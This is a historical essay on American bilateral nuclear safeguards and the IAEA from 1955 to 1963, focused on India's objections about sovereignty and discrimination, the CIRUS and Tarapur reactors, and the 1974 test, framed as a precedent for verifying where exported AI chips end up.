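# Objections by India, Japan and other states to American nuclear inspectors, and what they predict for checks on AI chips

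## US bilateral safeguards and the rights they gave American inspectors

From 1955 the United States supplied reactors and nuclear fuel to other countries on condition that American officials could check what the buyers did with them. Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections used to confirm that nuclear supplies stay in peaceful use. They are bilateral when the supplying state applies them itself, under an agreement with the receiving state. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government body that ran both the country's weapons plants and its civil nuclear programme, applied the American safeguards. During the 1960s most of this work passed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation that began operating in Vienna in 1957.

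By then some buyers had complained that American inspection intruded on their sovereignty, or that it was imposed only on weak states. Resentment of American inspectors may have driven the suppliers to the IAEA, but these two facts alone don't establish that. The question also matters for AI chips, because the United States makes much the same request of foreign buyers when it checks where exported chips end up. To answer it, we first need to know what the inspectors were there to find and what the buyers had signed.

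### Why a civil reactor needs checking

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms of uranium-235. This process, called fission, releases heat and more neutrons, which split other atoms. Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not keep the reaction going but does absorb neutrons. An atom that absorbs one turns into plutonium over a few days, and plutonium can fuel a bomb. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel therefore makes potential weapons material as it runs, whatever its owner intends. To get the plutonium, an operator has to remove the used fuel and reprocess it, which means dissolving it and separating the plutonium chemically.

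Willrich (1966), in *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, cites testimony by the AEC's chairman that the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts could make more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms. Research reactors are much smaller and make far less plutonium, but their fuel can also be a worry, because uranium enriched to around 90 per cent uranium-235 can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. The rules on nuclear trade therefore distinguish source material (natural or depleted uranium and thorium), which cannot be used directly in a weapon, from special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium).

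Because peaceful and military work share so many steps, the Council of Europe described safeguards as essentially "a strict accounting of materials and inspection on the spot". In rough outline, the supplier knows how much uranium-235 it shipped, and the operator logs the reactor's power and the time each fuel element has spent in it. From those figures, a physicist can work out how much uranium-235 has burned and how much plutonium should be there. The inspector then compares these records with the fuel. If some is missing, the inspector can report it, but that does not ensure its return.

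American officials knew early on that this was an imperfect check. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis that draws on American and British archives, describes the Vitro Study, which the AEC commissioned in the mid-1950s. The study estimated that even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, a state could divert enough material from a power reactor to build a weapon within five years. An AEC task force concluded that only a highly intrusive system, covering all facilities and national records, could give maximum assurance, and that it would infringe industrial and personal privacy to an unprecedented degree. The AEC went ahead with exports anyway because it believed the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada would otherwise take the market. So even before the first buyer complained, inspectors could find out more only if the host accepted more intrusion.

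### What the agreements required

American law allowed nuclear exports only under an agreement for cooperation, a treaty-like document with the receiving government. Each agreement had to lie before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for 30 days before it took effect, as Senator John Pastore explained in hearings published as the committee's *Agreement for Cooperation With Euratom* (1959). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also prescribed certain guarantees, which recur in nearly the same words from one agreement to the next. The receiving government promised to maintain the safeguards, to use nothing it received for atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and to pass nothing on to unauthorised persons or to another country unless the Atomic Energy Commission agreed. Even with the Commission's consent, the new recipient needed its own agreement with Washington.

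Beyond these common promises, the terms depended on what the buyer wanted. The July 1955 agreement with Israel (*Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1955) covered research reactors. The June 1958 agreement with Japan (*Agreement for Cooperation*, World and Japan Database, 1958) extended to reactors that generate electricity.

| | Israel, 1955 (research) | Japan, 1958 (research and power) |
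|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 6 kg of uranium-235 in the country at a time, plus an allowance for fuel cooling or in transit; lease only | Up to 2,700 kg of uranium-235, net, over ten years; sale or lease |
| Enrichment | 20 per cent at most | 20 per cent at most, with up to 90 per cent possible for a materials-testing reactor |
| Used fuel | Back to the AEC, unaltered | Reprocessing in AEC plants or others acceptable to the AEC |
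| Paperwork | Records of power levels and fuel burn-up; annual reports | Operating records and reports as the United States required |
| American officials | Could observe leased fuel and the reactor "from time to time" | Access to places and data, with their own measurements |
| Surplus plutonium | No separate clause | American option to buy; storage where the AEC designated |

In the research agreement, Israel agreed to maintain the safeguards itself, and the Americans could visit to inspect. These light terms carried little risk because the fuel was leased, there was little of it, and it was returned when spent, along with any plutonium formed inside. But Ozga notes that the early agreements put little or no control on plutonium produced outside the supplied fuel elements, as when an operator places other uranium near the core, and that officials had recognised this loophole by 1956. The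 Japanese agreement closed it by covering any material produced through the use of American fuel or an American reactor. Its safeguards article is also a list of rights belonging to the United States, rather than a promise by the recipient to maintain safeguards.

The fourth item on that list, the inspection clause, let the United States designate personnel after consulting the Japanese government. These personnel "shall have access in Japan to all places and data" needed to check the accounts of the material, and could make "such independent measurements as may be deemed necessary". The text required only consultation, so on its face Japan had no veto over who came, though it could send its own officials to accompany them. Inspectors could ask for the operating records and check the figures against their own measurements. They could also go beyond the reactor hall to a fuel store, or examine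 a private company's books, if they needed to do so to trace American material or something made with it.

Other rights gave the United States more influence over the buyer's planning than inspections did. It could review the design of a reactor before supplying it, and the design of any plant that was to use or process American material. The AEC decided where Japan sent its used American fuel for reprocessing. If Japan was not currently using plutonium for civil purposes and the United States did not buy it, Japan had to put it in storage designated by the AEC. If Japan broke the terms and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand its materials and equipment back.

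The inspectors' rights did not extend to anything Japan built or mined without American help. The two governments recorded, in notes exchanged on the day of signature, that Americans would use what they learned on inspections solely to determine that the help was put to civil use, which presumably mattered to firms with designs to protect. Japanese negotiators had also asked about the American option to buy plutonium. The State Department answered in May 1958 by pointing to a 1956 presidential statement that the United States would use such purchases only for peaceful purposes. This was a statement of policy, and Japan gained no right to inspect American plants to check that it was followed.

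Early complaints about American inspectors were mostly about what the agreements allowed. They can hardly have rested on long experience of the inspectors, who had few reactors to visit. In a progress report covering December 1957 to June 1958, Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the AEC and the State Department counted six American-built reactors in use abroad. AEC teams had inspected their start-up and first operation without difficulty, though the two agencies still called inspection "potentially a serious political problem". Two years later, in the U.S. Department of State's *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, officials wrote that American unilateral safeguards had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them adequately. The department was defending a rival system at the time, so it had reason to run the American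 one down.

### A model for the IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, and the talks with Moscow that followed were slow. The U.S. Department of State's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account from October 1956, describes the notes exchanged. In April 1954 Soviet diplomats objected that generating atomic electricity on an industrial scale would produce more weapons material, and they wanted a ban on the use of nuclear weapons first. The Americans replied that there were ways to guard against diversion. The next formal Soviet answer came on 22 September, and a day later Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the General Assembly that the United States would carry on with other interested countries.

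The United States turned to bilateral deals that same autumn and, according to Ozga, intended their safeguards to serve as a model for the IAEA's. Officials wanted the power-reactor agreements to be the same in substance as those the IAEA would later make, so that no buyer could get lighter terms from the United States than from the agency. The Americans therefore had an international system in mind before they had any bilateral inspectors in the field, which complicates the account in which resentment of those inspectors came first and the IAEA second.

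Seventy states signed the IAEA's Statute on 26 October 1956. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), written by two former advisers in the negotiations, one of them an AEC official, stresses that a state accepted inspection when it took help from the agency, not merely by joining. The twelve governments that prepared the draft had also allowed the IAEA to apply safeguards to a bilateral arrangement if the parties asked it to, and this second route to inspection became the important one. A supplier and a recipient who want this sign a three-party transfer agreement with the IAEA, transferring the safeguarding of their bilateral deal to the agency.

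The 1958 agreement with Japan already allowed IAEA safeguards to replace the American rights by consent. In it, the two governments affirmed a common interest in using the agency's services "as soon as practicable". If consultations on the matter failed, either side could terminate the agreement. Japan and the United States signed a transfer agreement in September 1963, and the World and Japan Database has the text under the title *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963).

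Buyers who disliked intrusive inspections would not obviously have fared better under the IAEA. Bechhoefer and Stein called its powers of access unprecedented and judged them substantially the same as those of American inspectors. The IAEA Statute looks, if anything, stronger than the Japanese clause. It let inspectors go in "at all times" and see any person whose job involved the safeguarded material, and the Japanese text spells out neither right. The agency could also approve designs, while the Americans could only review them. Bechhoefer and Stein did think that some countries might prefer an international agency to nationals of the United States. In 1957 that was a guess about how buyers would feel. Since IAEA inspectors could ask for just as much, any such preference would have been about who the inspectors were.

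### Who went uninspected

The agreements let American officials inspect the recipient but gave the recipient no right to inspect anything in the United States. Reciprocal safeguards were conceivable at the time, and Ozga mentions that Canada's agreements occasionally provided for them. The State Department argued inside the government that other countries would accept controls more readily if the United States put some on itself, but nobody pursued the proposal. According to Ozga, the United States had no intention during the IAEA talks of accepting meaningful inspection of its civil programme, and Britain would have found it hard to accept such inspection because its civil and military programmes were fully integrated.

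According to Ozga, the first agreements among the United States, Britain and Canada, the three leading Western suppliers, contained no safeguards on supplied materials, no inspection rights and no commitment to report quantities. Britain and the United States signed their civil agreement on 15 June 1955, four weeks before the Israeli one (UK Parliament, *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1955). The lack of checks is defensible for Britain, which already had the bomb, because Washington would have learned little from checking whether it was diverting American fuel to make one. That defence does not extend to Canada, which had no bomb. London and Washington were also drawn to a scheme in which the IAEA would control every nuclear project in every country without nuclear weapons, though they could see that others would reject it as unequal.

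A larger exception followed in 1958. Euratom, the atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, wanted American reactors with a total capacity of a million kilowatts but would not accept American inspectors. In May, Dulles told the head of the AEC in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to the Chairman* that insisting on them would end the negotiations. He wrote that the new community needed "a status of equality" and could not accept outside inspection at least until the major powers did so too. IAEA inspection would not solve the problem, because the Europeans expected its teams to include Soviet and East European staff. Under Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958), the community therefore ran its own safeguards on up to 30,000 kilograms of American uranium-235. The United States helped to set up the system, had a right to consultations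 and exchanges of visits, and could end the programme if the system fell short of agreed principles. These rights were stronger than those it had in Britain or Canada, but much weaker than those it had in Japan under an agreement from the same year. In the report that Lay circulated, the AEC and the State Department expected criticism from countries that had been given other terms, and justified the exception by Euratom's ties to NATO and American support for European unity.

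### Two objections

Buyers made two kinds of complaint, which speakers often mixed. The sovereignty objection is that foreign officials with rights of entry limit a state's control of its own territory or economy. The discrimination objection is that the checks bind recipients but not suppliers or favoured states. Both came up at the 1956 conference on the IAEA's Statute, where, according to Ozga's summary, states attacked the safeguards article as an infringement of sovereignty, as economic imperialism and as a division of the world into inspectors and inspected. India was among the most persistent critics.

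The sovereignty and discrimination objections call for different remedies. International inspectors may answer the sovereignty objection. They are still foreign, but they do not report to the government that sells the fuel, and the host has a vote in the organisation that sends them. They do not answer the discrimination objection if they inspect only the buyers. That objection calls for equal application, meaning that the supplier opens its own reactors to the same checks or that no country's allies are exempt. Equal application does not resolve the sovereignty objection, since a state that objects to inspectors in its plants will not necessarily object less because the Americans have them too.

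At the same conference, Poland proposed making the Statute's obligations subject to states' sovereign rights, with support from Ceylon, Czechoslovakia, India, Mexico and the Soviet Union. The conference rejected the amendment, which was aimed at international inspection. Ozga finds that in the early bilateral talks, mostly developed countries resisted inspection, while less developed ones had no significant objection. The reluctant buyers did not want inspection by either the seller or the agency. Willrich records that the Soviet Union asked for no explicit safeguards in its own deals, ostensibly out of deference to the recipient's sovereignty. Ozga reports, however, that it required recipients to return used fuel and that most also took in Soviet technicians, some of whom were trained to spot diversion.

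Euratom's case shows how hard the motives can be to separate. Dulles wrote that the community could not accept outside inspection until the major powers did. He was reporting an objection to discrimination, and the remedy it implied was to inspect American and British plants too. Euratom instead obtained inspection by its own staff, which met the six members' objection about sovereignty but gave every other buyer another example of discrimination.

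## India's case against safeguards, 1956 to 1961

### The CIRUS reactor

India made both complaints, and set them out at length in March 1960. By then Canada was already helping it build a reactor on terms that left most of the inspecting to India. Canada had agreed in April 1956 to supply the research reactor, CIRUS, for peaceful purposes. CIRUS ran on natural uranium and used heavy water to slow the neutrons. Heavy water absorbs so few neutrons that the uranium needs no enrichment, so India could make fuel from its own uranium. The reactor would also produce plutonium.

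Canada was to provide half of the first load of fuel and wanted safeguards on it. India replied that its word was enough and, according to Ozga, hinted that it would turn to Moscow if Canada pressed the point. The Canadians feared that Indian-made fuel would fail, and that France or Belgium might sell India fuel without conditions. The fear was reasonable in the French case, since Sarkar (2013), in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, traces French work with India back to a 1951 agreement to study a reactor together. Canada softened its demand. The United States supplied the heavy water, also without safeguards, because it had none for heavy water at the time.

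Canada eventually settled for a confidential letter from its High Commissioner in New Delhi to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, sent on 6 February 1960. That April, a Canadian diplomat let an American official read the letter but not keep a copy, and the American recorded its terms in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, for peaceful use only. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the elements once a year. If Canada asked, the two countries would jointly carry out an audit and write the report. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although the High Commissioner acknowledged that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made in the Indian fuel beside it. India could instead place an equivalent amount at Canada's disposal, at a fair market price.

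The American told his visitor that this meant Canada had no safeguards. The Canadian, speaking off the record, largely agreed. He said that Homi Bhabha, the physicist who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, had negotiated the original deal with the head of Canada's state reactor company before the Canadian foreign ministry knew of it. Three days later the Canadian returned with a milder explanation. He said that if Canada had walked away, India would have finished the reactor with its own fuel, and a breakdown would have damaged Canadian prestige. In both accounts, Canada had committed itself before it raised inspection.

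In April 1959 Bhabha asked the American ambassador for cooperation like that in the new Euratom agreement, under which the Europeans inspected themselves. The State Department sent its reply to the embassy in May, in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*. Officials doubted that the political case for Euratom applied to India. They said a power reactor would need detailed safeguards, run by either the United States or the IAEA, and they saw little value in negotiating further if India would accept neither.

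### The 1956 conference

Five months after the Canadian agreement, 81 states met in New York to settle the IAEA's Statute. India, supported by Ceylon, Egypt, Indonesia and others, argued that safeguards which applied only to some states were discriminatory and would hold back development. According to Ozga, these states wanted the agency to look only at projects it had helped, under terms negotiated with each state. They also wanted it not to track source material and to let recipients keep by-products such as plutonium. The United States and Britain answered that a state could then divert uranium the agency had supplied, and that the agency could do little about large stockpiles.

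Bhabha also pointed out that a technically capable state could accept every safeguard on an aided project and then use what it had learned in a parallel programme that nobody inspected. India was still making a version of this argument in 1960, when Ozga records it saying that peaceful cooperation could accidentally promote military programmes by spreading know-how. The argument is good, but it supports inspecting everything a recipient does, whereas India wanted the agency to inspect less.

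The delegates changed the safeguards article. India secured wording that limited the agency to safeguards relevant to the particular project or arrangement. The earlier draft had allowed the agency to authorise each use of plutonium produced in its projects. Under the final text, a state could keep what it needed for research and for reactors it had or was building, but had to deposit the rest. Gerard Smith, who wrote an account of the conference for the State Department, *Observations on the IAEA Conference* (National Security Archive), considered this a slight adjustment. He thought the agency had lost only the power to reject a peaceful project because it disliked the design. Ozga takes the loss more seriously, because the agency could no longer consider whether a project made economic or strategic sense before letting a state keep the plutonium.

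India also made concessions. Smith reported that India accepted agency control of source material, including uranium that a country put into an agency project, and of every later generation of material made from it. The Indians called this acceptance probationary, to last until East and West either reached an accommodation on disarmament or were plainly not going to. India also proposed that the agency give no help to countries with nuclear weapons programmes, but nobody took this up.

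These rules might never have mattered much to India itself. Smith observed that India had both raw materials and technical potential, and looked forward to doing without outside help before long. India was also keeping other options open. The AEC's chairman said that India was delaying its bilateral talks with Washington until the conference ended, according to commission minutes posted online by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

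### The note of March 1960

India set out its case most fully in a note of 28 March 1960. The American embassy in New Delhi had asked India for support at an upcoming meeting of the Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, on a set of safeguards rules. The embassy sent India's reply to the State Department (1960) and asked for answers to the objections, though it doubted that any argument would change India's position.

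India first objected to the choice of who would be inspected. It argued that the rules would bind only countries that sought the agency's aid, and that these were necessarily the less industrialised ones. Developed countries would remain free of control, which India considered discriminatory and contrary to the United Nations Charter. India was right that the rules left out the states with nuclear weapons. But it exaggerated in treating every country that sought aid as underdeveloped, since Japan, Finland and Norway were among the early applicants. The rules also allowed the agency to inspect a bilateral deal between any two states that requested it.

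India then called fissionable material "the life blood of the future economy of many states" and wrote that countries recently freed from colonial rule feared losing their independence, economic or otherwise, if outsiders inspected their power supply. It said these countries would be reassured only if the great powers submitted to the same system.

Some evidence suggests that Indians held this fear sincerely. In a 1954 speech that ThePrint reproduces, Nehru had already objected to American proposals for an agency that the United Nations would set up but not control, and that could post its own guards on foreign soil. In the autumn of 1959 the Soviet atomic official Vasily Emelyanov told the British physicist Sir John Cockcroft that Indians had asked him whether developing atomic energy could be consistent with freedom. *Safeguards* (1959), from the British Embassy in Washington, contains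 Cockcroft's record of the talks. The fear also had some basis, because American agreements gave the supplier a say over a buyer's plans. A supplier that controls the fuel can shut down a power station, which an inspector's visit does not do.

The most technical part of the note concerned reactors and other equipment, which the diplomats called hardware. India argued that these were ordinary goods, freely available from several countries whose manufacturers had invested heavily and needed sales. It said a reactor alone could not give a country a bomb, because the reactor needed a continuous supply of nuclear material, and that a country advanced enough to make weapons could build its own reactor. Safeguards on hardware would therefore burden only countries that could not make weapons.

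Some of this argument was sound. Emelyanov thought that India could probably build a power station without foreign help, and that controls were needed only at enrichment plants and at plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. Inspecting those plants is a defensible choice, because plutonium can't be used in a weapon until it is separated from the used fuel. But India was planning a separation plant of its own, which Cockcroft believed Emelyanov did not know, and it was not offering to have that plant inspected. India's argument also assumed that a country had to obtain nuclear material from abroad, when a country with its own uranium and a reactor like CIRUS can make its own plutonium.

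Bhabha told British officials that he saw merit in safeguards on fissile material but questioned the need for them on hardware, according to a record summarised in Nonproarchive's *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), part of an online collection of Foreign Office papers. The British representative replied that his government was committed to safeguards on both and was unlikely to abandon the policy while talks on disarmament and a nuclear test ban continued, and the two sides took the matter no further.

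India made a similar case for natural uranium and thorium. It wrote that some countries were supplying large amounts to others for military purposes, so it could not accept controls on the same materials when they were bought for peaceful use. India argued that a promise of peaceful use should be enough, and that onerous conditions would lead countries to mine their own deposits, even at greater cost. It had argued the same in 1959, when Japan asked the IAEA for three tonnes of uranium. The suppliers were poorly placed to reply. Ozga notes that Britain applied no controls to its natural uranium exports in the mid-1950s, and that Canada would not demand safeguards on uranium unless everyone else did. Still, India was withdrawing what it had conceded in 1956, and if both natural uranium and reactors were exempt, nobody would have had grounds to inspect a plant like CIRUS.

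India concluded that only a system covering all nations without distinction would be both fair and effective. Until the world was ready for that, it would accept safeguards on special fissionable material alone, with reasonable quantities exempt. It reasoned that a country unable to produce such material could not make a bomb, while a country determined to have one would produce the material whatever the cost. The second claim undercuts India's own proposal, because if cost never deters a determined country, safeguards on enriched uranium are as pointless as safeguards on reactors. The suppliers could reply that cost and delay were worth imposing even if they did not stop every country.

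That April, the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, discussed India's position with the French foreign minister. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the position surprised Herter because India had spoken so often against the spread of atomic weapons. He worried about the precedent of supplying atomic equipment without safeguards, and did not specifically fear that India wanted a bomb. His concern was therefore mostly about other buyers, and would have been the same had India been right about its own reactors. The French minister observed that the Indian order was worth tens of millions of dollars and that the Soviet Union asked for no safeguards.

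### Nehru's answer to Macmillan

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, raised the subject with Nehru at a Commonwealth conference in 1960 and gave him a paper explaining why India should accept safeguards. Nehru replied with a long memorandum. Viscount Hood, of the British embassy in Washington, described it to Philip Farley of the State Department on 12 July, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Nehru opposed both bilateral and IAEA safeguards as discriminatory and onerous. He wanted none on plants, equipment or unprocessed source material, although India might consider a limited form for enriched material. Britain later gave the Americans a copy of the memorandum and asked them not to tell India.

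The British also inferred from the memorandum that India thought accepting safeguards would lower its international prestige. Farley agreed that prestige was a large part of India's objection. This made India harder to satisfy than if it had objected only on grounds of sovereignty and discrimination, because a government worried about its standing may mind being seen as a country that needs inspecting, whoever sends the inspectors.

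Hood worried mainly about trade. India was expected to invite bids for a power station, perhaps as early as August, and seemed to want a reactor that ran on natural uranium, which made the problem most acute for Britain. British firms needed the work because the government had just cut back its nuclear programme at home. They would object strongly if safeguards kept them out of a Commonwealth country while Soviet and French firms could bid. The Soviet Union had said publicly that it would supply India with a power reactor without safeguards, and the British government feared that it would become India's only supplier.

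The British had considered standing firm, or letting British and American firms bid without safeguards in cases as important as this one. They had also considered two compromises. Britain could waive bilateral safeguards at first if India promised to accept the IAEA's once these were ready, but the tone of Nehru's memorandum left little hope that India would. Or Britain could offer reciprocity, by letting inspectors check the plutonium it recovered from India's used fuel or by setting aside an equal amount for peaceful use under safeguards. Hood thought India very unlikely to agree to this either. He asked whether safeguards were now just a holding operation, and whether they were worth the opening they gave to Moscow.

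Farley said the timing could not be worse, because the IAEA's General Conference was due to discuss the safeguards rules in September. He thought too much was at stake there to give up safeguards before every other course had failed. The United States was considering offering some of its own facilities for IAEA inspection, but the offer would have to be modest and India could easily criticise it. He also acknowledged that India considered IAEA safeguards "even less desirable than bilateral safeguards". The United States would still concentrate on the conference, because a clear consensus in favour of the agency's system would put pressure on India.

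Farley did not explain why India would prefer bilateral safeguards. One possible reason is that it could bargain over them, as it had with Canada, whereas the IAEA was writing rules for everyone. American officials expected India to dislike IAEA safeguards more than bilateral ones, and hoped that other governments' support would wear down its resistance. At least in India's case, then, they did not see IAEA safeguards as a concession to the buyer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that resentment of American inspectors led to inspections being moved to the IAEA.

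India invited bids for a 300-megawatt station but still refused safeguards on the fuel and the plutonium. British ministers decided to insist on them, as Nonproarchive's *Pages 76-77 from FCO 371_149472* (2023) records. Canada, which had not required safeguards at CIRUS, told the French that it would require adequate bilateral safeguards if Canadian firms bid (Nonproarchive's *Page 132 from FCO 371_149472* (2023) summarises the telegram). France would not commit itself. Its official in charge of nuclear matters, a M. de Rose, asked why his country should accept the obligations of the nuclear club without the privileges. India's arguments about fairness had not changed Britain's position, but the British representative raised the possibility that Britain would drop safeguards too if France, a possible competitor, did not apply them. Nonproarchive's *Pages 38-40 from FCO 371_149472* (2023)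 summarises this exchange with de Rose.

### The first IAEA safeguards document

The rules India was resisting had been in preparation since the spring of 1959. The State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960) gives their history. The IAEA's staff produced a long and complicated draft, parts of which even the United States disliked. The Board provisionally approved a shorter set of principles in September 1959, but in January 1960 the Soviet bloc and neutral countries attacked the detailed procedures. The Board then gave the whole text to a committee of experts from seven countries, including India, the Soviet Union and the United States. The committee's report, the IAEA's *The Agency's Functions Under Articles III.5 and 6 and XII* (1960), is dated 25 February 1960.

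In early April the Board voted 16 to 0 for the revised text, with India, Ceylon and the three Soviet-bloc members abstaining. According to a telegram from Vienna in the National Security Archive, the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) did not vote and Indonesia was absent. India had written as though it spoke for the less developed countries, but Brazil, Mexico, Peru, the Philippines and Venezuela all voted yes, as did Japan. Although the Statute did not require the General Conference's approval, the Board decided by 19 votes to 1 to send the Conference the document, with Canada opposing the delay.

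At the conference that autumn, India drafted a resolution that Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia co-sponsored. Ozga describes it as an attempt to replace the proposed controls with a voluntary system that states would run themselves, which was close to what India already had with Canada. The sponsors also wanted to limit rigorous safeguards to states that had developed economies or were technically advanced. This would have shifted the burden from poor countries to richer recipients, whereas India had proposed a universal system in its note. The resolution failed, and India voted against the safeguards document. The conference returned the document to the Board with its comments, and India and Ceylon tried again with a reworked resolution in January 1961. The Board adopted the document on 31 January, and the IAEA issued it as INFCIRC/26.

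Four weeks later two members of the Indian parliament asked whether India had rejected the safeguards because they infringed its sovereignty. The government replied, in the Indian Parliament's *Written Answers* (1961), that India had voted against the safeguards because they would affect countries that went to the agency for help, but not the advanced countries that had no need of it. Even when asked directly about sovereignty, the government did not mention it and publicly objected to discrimination instead.

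INFCIRC/26 was a modest system. It covered only reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts, a measure of heat output. The reactors India wanted to buy would have exceeded that limit even if the power station were split into two units of 150 megawatts each, so the document could not yet have applied to the purchase India was trying to protect. The rules covered nuclear material only as far as the first generation of by-products, although India had accepted control of all generations in 1956. Operators would report twice a year. Inspectors could examine the plant, take samples and check the accounts, but even a large plant would receive at most six routine inspections a year. They could make a special inspection only after the state itself had reported an unusual event.

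India lost on its main points, because safeguards applied to reactors, specialised equipment and source material that the agency supplied. It did win some concessions on quantities. In the version that the State Department summarised in 1960, a country could hold up to two tonnes of natural uranium without safeguards. If it held up to ten tonnes, it would have to file one routine report a year and would receive no routine inspections. Ozga judges that the result satisfied nobody, because the states under inspection remained hostile and the supporters of safeguards gained little security.

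### The 1974 test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground, using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

According to Frontline, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned in February 1964 that India would be able to produce weapons-grade plutonium free of any safeguards within four to six months, though it had no evidence that India was about to do so. In a telegram, the State Department (1970) set out the American view that India would breach the terms of supply if it used plutonium from American-assisted reactors in explosives of any kind, including ones it called peaceful. A month later, in the State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), officials recognised that India might read the agreement differently, which would leave Washington in a very awkward situation.

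The test is strong evidence against India's claim that reactors needed no safeguards. India produced the plutonium for the device in a foreign-supplied reactor that ran on natural uranium and American heavy water, then separated it in its own plant. No supplier had sent India special fissionable material for the device, so the interim system that India proposed in 1960 would have given inspectors nothing to check at any stage.

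Safeguards on CIRUS would not necessarily have prevented the test. India might have built a similar reactor itself, as it said any capable country could, and inspectors could have reported the removal of fuel from CIRUS but not stopped it. Under safeguards, though, India would have had to break an agreement openly or spend years on its own reactor, and either would have given Canada and the United States warning. Because India had only promised peaceful use, the two countries had to argue after the test about what "peaceful" meant.

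It is less certain whether India's leaders were already protecting a weapons option in 1960. Weiss, in *India and the NPT*, writes that Bhabha was undoubtedly interested in nuclear weapons from the start but was not the public face of Indian policy on them. If Weiss is right, some of the case against safeguards on hardware may have served a purpose that Nehru's diplomats did not share or know about. The discrimination objection does not depend on their motives, and India continued to make it after its 1974 nuclear test. On 19 June 1974, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the American ambassador that India would support a complete ban on nuclear tests if it included everybody and did not discriminate, according to the US Embassy in New Delhi's *Meeting with Prime Minister, June 19, 1974* (1974). She said the countries with stockpiles of weapons were responsible for moving in that direction.

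## The Tarapur reactors, where India accepted American safeguards

On 8 August 1963, eleven years before its nuclear test, India signed an agreement that let American officials inspect a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. In 1960 it had rejected safeguards on reactors, no matter who applied them. India accepted the inspectors in exchange for money and fuel, but it never announced a change of mind, and the agreement was worded so that it could officially keep its old position.

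### What each side wanted

India had planned a station that ran on natural uranium. According to testimony in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), an American company, probably Westinghouse, asked if it could offer a reactor that used enriched uranium instead, and India agreed as a courtesy. Firms from Britain, France, Canada and the United States submitted bids, and the two lowest were American. India chose General Electric, which offered two reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts.

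India could not enrich uranium, so these reactors would make it dependent on a foreign supplier for as long as they ran. That dependence conflicted with India's stated fear of outsiders controlling its power supply. But the reactors' need for enriched uranium also made a compromise possible, because India had been willing even in 1960 to accept safeguards on that fuel.

The Bombay region needed electricity. The main coalfields were about 800 miles away, there was little hydroelectric power nearby, and India already imported oil. India was also short of foreign currency. The American offer came with a loan of up to $80 million from the US Agency for International Development (AID) to cover the reactors' foreign-currency cost. India would have 40 years to repay, including a grace period of up to ten, and would pay a yearly fee of 0.75 per cent. The AEC would also let India spread payment for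 the first load of fuel over 20 years.

Bhabha had asked British officials whether their insistence on safeguards, which the Americans shared, would deter some companies from bidding, according to a record summarised by Nonproarchive. France was willing to sell India reactors without safeguards. Sarkar concludes that India passed over the French offer because of the cheap American loan. She attributes the loan to the Export-Import Bank, but the committee's records show that it came from AID.

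The loan also depended on the safeguards, because AID would not sign it until the two governments had an agreement for cooperation. Its other conditions gave American officials a say in matters that had nothing to do with weapons. AID had to approve General Electric's contract and India's choice of consulting engineers. It wanted satisfactory arrangements for customs clearance and for connecting the station to the grids of two Indian states, and it expected regular reports and audits. India evidently could tolerate a good deal of foreign oversight for a project it valued. But India also cared about its standing, and a lender's checks on how its money is spent do not imply that the borrower might build a bomb.

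American officials had political reasons for making the offer. They expected China to test a nuclear weapon soon, and the ambassador in New Delhi, John Kenneth Galbraith, argued that a power station would give India a peaceful achievement of its own. They also hoped that American technology would make India less likely to build a bomb. India had just lost a border war with China, fought in October and November 1962, and had asked Washington for military help. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the IAEA and one of the main negotiators, told the committee that the deal mattered partly because India was a leader of the developing countries and had "not always been friendly to safeguards". He expected success with India to help in negotiations with other buyers.

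### Fuel, equipment and access

India accepted safeguards on both the fuel and the equipment that the United States provided for Tarapur. The safeguards article, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), applies to "any material, equipment or device" the United States provided for the plant. Sarkar calls the American reactors "partially safeguarded", which might wrongly suggest that the safeguards covered only the fuel.

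India recorded its disagreement in the same paragraph. "In contrast to the position of the United States", it accepted the article's application to equipment only because Tarapur would run on American enriched uranium and on plutonium made from it, so safeguards on the equipment would follow from safeguards on the fuel. This reasoning saved face and was also sound. Inspectors have to enter a reactor to follow its fuel, and covering the equipment separately would make a difference only if India loaded other fuel, which the agreement forbade. The United States got the coverage it wanted, and India set no precedent for the natural-uranium reactors it still hoped to buy. In a joint statement of 29 June 1963, the two governments said that neither had given up its basic position on equipment.

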